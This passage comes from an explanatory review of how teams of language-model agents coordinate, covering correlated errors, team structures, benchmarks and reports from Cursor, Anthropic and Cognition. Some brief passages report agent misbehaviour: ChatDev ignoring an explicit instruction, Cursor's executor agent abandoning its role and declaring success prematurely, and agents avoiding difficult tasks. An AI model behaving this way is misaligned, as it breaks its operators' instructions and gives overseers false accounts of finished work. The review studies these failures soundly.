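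Of the tasks that each team had solved without faults, the GPT-5 team still solved 6.3% and the DeepSeek-V3 team 70.6%. The experiment measured obedience to a bad instruction, not how readily each model accepts a faulty partner's claims. GPT-5's judge accepted the errors, as its prompt told it to, while DeepSeek's judge often checked anyway. When Jia and colleagues inserted false statements into another team, MetaGPT, without instructing any agent to trust them, GPT-5 still solved 45% of its tasks, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3.

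### Agreement without correctness

If two copies each accept a share p of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two copies each err 10% of the time, the chance that both err on the same question is 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always err together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates this chance with a more general formula that allows the two error rates to differ. The paper tested 15 models by reading judgments from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations, and rose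 from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than its model family.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester can ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do this share an error.

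The method misses any model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Two copies of such a model agree with each other, and neither contradicts itself. They could divide up a task and follow the same plan without conflict while relying on a false belief. Agreement among copies is therefore evidence that they can act coherently, but not that they are right. To find the error, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on their shared judgment, such as a calculation by ordinary software.

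## The same model under different structures

Several studies keep the model fixed and change only the coordination structure, which shows how much of a team's performance its weights leave undecided.

### Redesigning ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a simulated software company, while keeping GPT-4o and the user's requests the same. Clearer role prompts raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. In a separate test, adding a step that checked each program against the overall aims of the task raised the rate by 15.6 points.

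The original reviewers had mostly made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled and had comments. They approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves, although GPT-4o almost certainly knew the rules of chess. The extra step gave the copies a chance to use such knowledge.

Even the better redesign of ChatDev failed on about half the tasks or more, depending on whether the original success rate was 33% or 25%; the April 2025 preprint gives both figures. Cemri and colleagues call the gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points statistically significant, but three and five extra successes in 32 tasks would produce the same gains, so the results may depend on very few programs. Similar changes to AG2 also helped. Across the two systems, completion rates rose only slightly where they were already good and otherwise stayed low.

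A clearer request didn't always help. When asked for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, ChatDev wrote a program with a small, fixed list of words. When Cemri and colleagues then told it not to use a fixed list, it still used one and introduced new errors.

### Ten ways to organize a software team

In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build web applications from written requirements. An automated grader scored each application from 0 to 100, and each team had up to three rounds to improve it. The model, project and grader stayed the same while the team's organization changed.

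Some of the ten structures divide the work by feature or by technical layer. In a pipeline, an architect, two programmers and a tester pass the work along in a fixed order. In other structures, agents write tests first, work under a project manager, or review each other's proposed changes as open-source developers do. The table gives the best and worst results for five models on one project, an instant-messaging app, using the highest score from the three rounds.

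| Model | Best structure | Worst structure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Division by feature: 97 | Tests first: 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | Adversarial testing: 96 | Project manager: 86 |
| GLM-5.2 | Adversarial testing: 92 | Tests first: 64 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Pipeline: 90 | Open-source review: 43 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Project manager: 89 | Rotating roles: 47 |

Even if structure had no effect, random variation with a standard deviation of 5 points would put the best of ten scores about 15 points above the worst on average. Chance could therefore explain GPT-5.5's gap of 10 points, but not DeepSeek v4 Pro's gap of 47. Ren and colleagues conclude that heavy managerial oversight lowers quality, yet a project manager was the best choice for DeepSeek v4 Flash here.

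Averages over all ten projects are more reliable. After three rounds, DeepSeek v4 Pro averaged 86.6 with rotating roles and 69.2 with open-source review. GLM-5.2 averaged 87.6 in a pipeline and 69.9 with open-source review. The cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 80.6 when its teams wrote tests first, 11.4 points higher than DeepSeek v4 Pro with open-source review.

One project, a system for managing a company's equipment, suggests why the division of work matters. A single operation in this system has to update the database, keep each business unit's data separate and add to an audit log. Teams that divided the work by feature, so that one agent handled the whole operation, averaged 82.4. Teams that divided it by technical layer averaged 57.2, probably because no agent was responsible for the whole operation.

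Structure couldn't make up for a model that was too weak. Qwen3.6-Flash scored zero on the messaging app under all ten structures.

### Rules about who may edit the code

Pairs of copies working on one codebase did much better when they took turns. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested whether software could decide when the copies needed to take turns. The test used 30 pairs of features from *CooperBench*, half of them labelled as conflicting, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote all the code.

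Before coding began, a planner listed the parts of the program each agent expected to change. Under the strict rule, an agent reserved everything on its list, and the two agents took turns if their lists overlapped. Under the flexible rule, an agent at first reserved only what it was sure to need. It could claim other listed parts later, but the software blocked any edit outside the list.

| Rule | Success on conflicting pairs | Success on compatible pairs | Runs with turn-taking |
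|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| Strict | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Flexible | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Always take turns | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The strict rule raised overall success from 23.3% to 50.0%, with the same model writing the code. But it did so by making the agents take turns in almost every run, including 93% of the runs with compatible features. Always making them take turns worked equally well and cost about a quarter as much, because it needed no planner.

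The flexible rule did no better overall than having no rule, with a success rate of 22.2%. It helped with conflicting features but cut success on compatible ones from 40% to 11%. In 46 of 90 runs, it stopped an agent from editing code outside its list. In all but one of those cases, the agent had listed the right file but not the right part of it. An agent often discovers what it needs to change only after it starts working, and the software provided no way to extend the list.

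The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 30 pairs came from only seven tasks. The strict rule's gain was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 60.0.

### Five ways to make a forecast

Structure made less difference to accuracy in a forecasting experiment. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Maksym Nechepurenko and Pavel Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Every agent used the same model, tools and basic prompt, and none could search the web.

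The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Structure | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in a pipeline | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A lead agent with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
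| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market's prices scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the teams. No difference between structures was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the questions that every structure completed, the scores for a lead agent and simple averaging differed by only 0.0002, although the lead agent's team cost three times as much.

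Discussion until agreement had the worst score, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to confirm whether it is really worse. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty, which depends only on the questions, was 0.249. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The teams that had to agree did worst on both, with a calibration error of 0.026 and a resolution of 0.094, compared with 0.013 and 0.109 for the pipeline.

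The case studies include a team that suppressed a minority view and a pipeline that passed false confidence from one stage to the next. In a pipeline, later agents build on the first agent's work, so they may never question a mistake in it. The first stage usually did its job on these 100 questions, which helps explain the pipeline's good average.

The effect of structure may depend on the subject. Scores ranged from 0.120 to 0.241 on economics questions but differed by only 0.012 on sports. But each subject had just 16 or 17 questions. The experiment also didn't test a single agent, so it can't show whether any of the five teams did better than one agent would have.

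### Teams and single agents with the same budget

A team often uses far more computing power than one agent, so it may perform better only because it does more work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. In the main comparison, all the agents in a team ran the same model.

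Independent agents worked separately, and another step joined their outputs without checking them. Centralized teams had a lead agent, and decentralized teams discussed the problem until they reached a consensus. The table gives a single agent's score for five kinds of task, followed by each team's change relative to that score.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
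| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts are largely separate. One agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation, and a lead agent then combines what they find.

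Crafting steps have to happen in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. In this case, the team structure created a coordination problem that wasn't part of the task.

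On the sixth kind of task, which involved working at a computer's command line, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, and centralized teams did 19% worse. This result comes closest to supporting the view that copies need no organization, but the independent agents didn't communicate, so it isn't evidence that they could act together. The test also had only 20 tasks for each model and team.

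Averaged over all the tasks and structures, the teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent. The comparison may even have favored the teams, because the hybrid teams, which combined a lead agent with direct messages between members, seem to have used more tokens. Kim and colleagues state that they matched token use, but they report five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents as for hybrid teams. Both succeeded about 46% of the time, so equal token use would have made the two figures nearly equal.

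Kim and colleagues also propose as a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The rule is only a rough guide because, with just six benchmarks, the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between runs on the same benchmark. On the office tasks, an exception to the rule, decentralized teams improved on a single agent's score of 63%.

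Other researchers have also found that a single agent is hard to beat. Kim and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which the benefits of teams shrank as models improved. They also cite Smit and colleagues, who found that debate doesn't reliably beat taking the most common of several answers from one model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

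Replacing some of the copies with a different model didn't solve the problem. Among 13 mixed teams doing web research, the centralized ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. The decentralized ones scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger model.

### A market instead of a manager

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents compete for the right to act instead of being given fixed jobs. All the agents run the same model, whose weights never change. Each agent has a prompt that describes when to act, another that describes what to do, a fixed bid and some virtual money.

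At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions fit the situation acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. Suppose agent A bids 3 and plans a solution, and then agent B bids 5, completes the solution and earns a reward of 10. A gains 2 because it paid 3 and received 5, while B paid 5 and received 10, so it gains 5. A therefore profits from useful preparation even though it never receives the reward.

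Agents also pay rent. When an agent goes bankrupt, the system replaces it with a new one whose prompts are meant to correct the bankrupt agent's mistakes. The system also creates new agents by slightly changing the richest agents' prompts. Over many practice problems, the market keeps the agents that contribute to successful solutions.

A group running Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, below a single agent's 51.9%. In its best run, the group improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, repeats the comparison between that best score and the single agent's.

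The low starting score is partly due to the design, which limited each agent to writing 64 to 256 tokens at a time. The single agent had no such limit, but it also had no prompts evolved through practice. The improvement shows how much structure can help agents with fixed weights, but not that the group is better than one agent. According to John, a comparison with equal computing budgets is planned but not yet done.

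The market did better on financial research, where the group averaged 52.5% and a single agent 45.0%. Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the market. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without new agents based on the richest, and 26.0% without replacements based on the bankrupt ones. The last two versions did much worse than a single agent, so an incomplete structure can be worse than no team.

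Qi and colleagues describe the coordination as emerging without central control. That is true of the division of labor, since nobody decides in advance which agent will act at each step. But people designed the auctions, payments, rent and replacement that coordinate the agents.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) also used auctions among agents running one small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with different prompts and access to different data. On a task of combining news reports, the group closed 82% of the gap between a single agent running the small model and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost.

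### What structure costs

In Ren and colleagues' messaging project, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 both when agents divided the work by technical layer and when they claimed tasks freely, but the first arrangement cost $191 and the second $988.

Adding communication channels can also create new mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, the rate of coordination failures, which included misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks, was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams, and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had both a lead agent and direct messages. Hybrid teams averaged 44 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

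Checks between agents can reduce errors. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not error rates. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

Larger teams need more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

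T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents and T is the number of turns. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although these are extrapolations from smaller teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studied teams building applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so even eight agents weren't necessarily cheaper than a smaller team.

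Strict message formats can also cause a team to lose answers. This happened in AgentVerse, and *MASLab* found similar format errors in two other multi-agent systems, MAD and DyLAN.

### Structure or just better instructions

Many of these structures consist partly or entirely of text in prompts. Examples include ChatDev's clearer roles, the four rules that helped pairs of copies combine their information, and the rule that told each dining philosopher which fork to take first. A skeptic could argue that such results show only that the copies needed better instructions, and that they could organize themselves if someone described the task properly.

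Such instructions would still come from outside the weights, but the argument does affect what the experiments show about teamwork. An instruction to compare a finished program with the task's aims might also help a single agent. Cemri and colleagues didn't give that check to a single agent, so some of ChatDev's 15.6-point gain may have nothing to do with coordination. However, an agent working alone has no use for a rule about who can end a conversation.

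A change of structure can also change what the agents know. When two programmers take turns, for example, the second can read the first one's finished code. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two teams differ in both structure and information, a difference in their results can't by itself show which was responsible. Taking turns may therefore help by preventing conflicting edits, supplying missing information, or both.

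An agent can ignore a rule in its prompt, as ChatDev did when it kept its fixed list of words. Software can make a rule impossible to break, but then a mistake in the rule can stop useful work, as when Nikolaev's flexible rule blocked agents from code they needed to edit.

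## Reports from working systems

Companies that run large teams of agents have published accounts of the structures they tried and the ones they gave up. These accounts are weaker evidence than experiments. Cursor and Cognition sell coding agents and Anthropic sells the Claude models, so all three have a reason to write about projects that went well. The accounts also rarely include a comparison group. For example, Cursor didn't build its web browser a second time with one agent and the same budget. The accounts are more useful on what went wrong, because a company has little to gain from inventing failures.

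### Locks and shared files

Cursor, which makes a code editor, set its agents to build a web browser from scratch. At first they all had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. It had to lock the file first so that two agents couldn't write at once. Wilson Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that 20 agents got about as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and more prompting didn't help.

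Cursor then dropped the lock and had software reject an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy. Shared habits may also have contributed, because equally cautious copies could each leave the hard task to another. The agents probably all ran the same model at this stage, since Lin mentions that Cursor later chose a model for each role instead of using "one universal model".

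A similar arrangement worked better at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, that wrote the compiler with no leader and no way to send messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, submitted the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

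Each of Carlini's locks covered one task, whereas Cursor's agents all competed for the same file. Git also resolved competing claims, so Carlini's system relied less on the agents understanding locking. Either of these differences, or the newer model, could explain the better result.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, examined what locks can and can't do. A pull request is a proposed code change. Abandoned attempts never become pull requests, so a history of pull requests leaves out much duplicated work. Sarkar built a tool called grite, which records every claim, edit and refusal inside Git, and used it for the study. The agents were simple scripts working through an abstract list of tasks, with no language model involved. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

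| Rule | Finished work that repeated a teammate's | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 410 | 2.3 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.8 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.0 |

A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent releases it, another can do the task again. The scripts skipped every task that the record listed as finished, so the 0% result was almost guaranteed. Real agents might not check the record, and grite can't force them to respect a lock. Sarkar plans to collect records from language-model agents, which would show how often they follow these rules.

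### Sixteen agents on one bug

Carlini's agents divided the work easily while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source project and tried to get it to compile.

Carlini's 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because compiling it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini notes that the agents usually worked on the "next most obvious" problem. Copies of one model are likely to find the same problem obvious, which is harmless when there are many problems to choose from but not when there is only one. Theory predicts this failure for identical agents in identical situations, and it happened here even though the agents shared a goal.

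To fix this, Carlini gave the agents different problems. A new test used GCC, an established compiler, on most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler on the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it broke, the agent could move some of those files to GCC and test again to narrow down the cause. Random selection led the agents to different bugs, much as coin flips lead the dining philosophers to make different choices. Carlini still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

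The agents also kept writing functions that the project already had. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and others to work on speed, documentation or the overall design. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes. Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor and the video game Doom. The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and even its optimized output ran less efficiently than GCC's unoptimized output. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

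Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models. Most previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't compile large projects. Better weights probably mattered a lot, then, although Carlini doesn't say whether the tests and the team stayed the same between attempts.

### From one lead agent to many planners

After the shared file failed, Cursor gave its agents different roles and went through three more designs.

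| Design | How it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner wrote a full plan, the executor assigned it to workers, and the judge decided whether to run another round | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems |
| Executor and workers | The executor planned, assigned, reviewed and merged the work | It stopped assigning tasks, did work itself and declared success too early |
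| Planners and workers | A main planner divided the project among subplanners, and each worker did one task | Cursor kept this design |

In the final design, workers don't communicate with each other. Each has its own copy of the code. When a worker finishes a task, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns or unexpected findings. The planner can then assign more work. Lin says the executor in the previous design had too many jobs at once.

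Cursor also removed an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. When every change had to be free of errors, many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and got in each other's way, as Carlini's agents had done with the kernel. Cursor therefore decided to tolerate minor errors, which other agents usually fixed soon afterwards. According to Lin, the error rate stayed low and stable.

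In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. Cursor's staff had split work on the browser into several streams and given each machine its own team, so the agents weren't quite one organization. Most changes didn't conflict, which Lin attributes to how well the planners divided the tasks.

The agents ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin's article gives a peak of about 1,000 code submissions an hour, but Lin recalled "thousands" in the interview. The project had nearly 30,000 submissions in total, so the week's average can't have been much above 180 an hour. Cursor mentions trillions of tokens but gives no price.

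Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*). When Cursor announced it, the project was failing its own automated checks and had no build instructions. Willison (2026) built the browser a few days later, after Cursor had added instructions, and described the result in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Pages were legible but had visible glitches. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was switched off because the agents hadn't finished that part.

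Lin considers prompts more important than the models or the software around them. When told to "generate many tasks", planners produced only a few, but their plans were much more ambitious when they were told to generate 20 to 100. Lin advises developers to write instructions only for things a model hasn't already learned to do, such as multi-agent collaboration.

### Cognition's change of position

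Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in its essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" (2025) that agents working together in 2025 produced only fragile systems (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan explained the reasoning with an example in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose a lead agent is copying the game Flappy Bird and asks one helper for the background and another for the bird. The first might draw a background that looks like a Mario game, while the second draws a bird in a completely different style.

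Giving both helpers the full conversation would reduce such misunderstandings, but Yan argued that it wouldn't eliminate them. Every action involves small decisions that nobody writes down, such as a visual style or a way of naming functions, and agents working at the same time can't see each other's. Yan therefore recommended that agents work in sequence. But the record of earlier work eventually becomes too long for the next agent to use, so Cognition trained a separate model to shorten it.

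About ten months later, Cognition announced that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now worked, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can investigate, advise or review, but only one edits the code. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a product Cognition had already released, in which one Devin divides a large job among others. Each helper can edit code in its own virtual machine, so the one-editor rule presumably applies to each piece of the job, not the whole project. Cognition doesn't name the model in that announcement or report how well the teams performed.

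In one system Cognition recommends, a second Devin reviews the first one's code without seeing its conversation. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Cognition's revised position, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. Cognition attributes this to the reviewer's short starting context, saying that models make worse decisions when their context is long. But it gives no figure for how many bugs the first Devin would have found by rechecking its own work, or how many a different model would have found. It also assumes that any bias the two agents share comes from good training, although the experiments on correlated errors show that shared mistakes can be a serious problem for reviewers.

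In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Age of Async Agents*, Yan also described Cognition's attempts to build real products by accepting all the code that agents wrote, without review. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks, after which changing the color of a button could mean finding ten slightly different versions of it. Carlini's agents, which definitely had identical weights, made the same kind of mistake when they duplicated functions. A copy may be inclined to write the same function as its predecessor, but it won't reuse a function it doesn't know about.

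Yan is also unsure how much large teams add. Cognition asked a single Devin to rebuild a Windows-style operating system, and Yan said it succeeded after running for long enough. Cognition didn't publish a measured comparison with a team.

### Leaders and helpers with different models

Anthropic's best-known multi-agent product, its research system, used two different models rather than copies of one. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes Claude Opus 4 leading the work while helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 searched for information in parallel. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, according to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*.

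The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent using as many tokens as the team might therefore have narrowed the gap. The design suits research because helpers can follow separate leads without editing shared work.

ZenML's *Building a Multi-Agent Research System for Complex Information Tasks* reports that early versions of Anthropic's system repeated searches and started too many helpers for simple questions. Vague instructions from the lead agent caused some of the duplication, so Anthropic had the lead agent describe each helper's task in detail.

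Cognition had its small, fast model, SWE-1.5, do the work and let it ask a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for help. SWE-1.5 wasn't good at recognizing when it needed help or what to ask. ZenML reports that Cognition got better results by pairing Claude and GPT models of similar strength, because each could take the subtasks it was better at. Cognition gives no figures for this benefit. Two copies of the same model wouldn't have it, because their skills would be the same.

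Cursor's final browser team may also have used more than one model. Lin found GPT-5.2 to be a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model trained specifically for coding, and Cursor now assigns models by role. Unlike Carlini's compiler, the browser therefore can't show what copies of one model would achieve.

### Coordination that nobody planned

The browser project did produce a small case of unplanned cooperation. One agent needed a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs a page's code, while other agents were still building one. Lin recalled that, without being told to, the agent added an existing engine called QuickJS as a temporary substitute until the others finished. This let it continue without waiting for them or duplicating their work.

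The agent still had to find out what the others were doing, because its weights didn't contain that information. Workers in Cursor's final design receive no messages from each other, so the agent probably learned this from the shared code or its task description. The case resembles the experiment in which agents found each other's results in a shared store, but it is a single anecdote that Lin told from memory.

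Cursor's agents later faced a much larger disruption when most of the project stopped working during a major reorganization of the browser's code. They restored it within a few days. Their planners were still dividing the work, so the recovery is better evidence that this structure could cope with disorder than that the agents could have managed without planners.

Lin suggests that the resemblance between Cursor's final design and a human software team is emergent, because nobody trained the models to work that way. The planners did decide when to create subplanners, but Lin's group chose the roles, and only after agents with equal status had failed to organize themselves.

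Cognition let any Devin create other Devins and send them messages. Yan said this produced "a really chaotic world". For everyday work, Cognition still found it most practical to have one Devin divide the job and give each helper a separate part.
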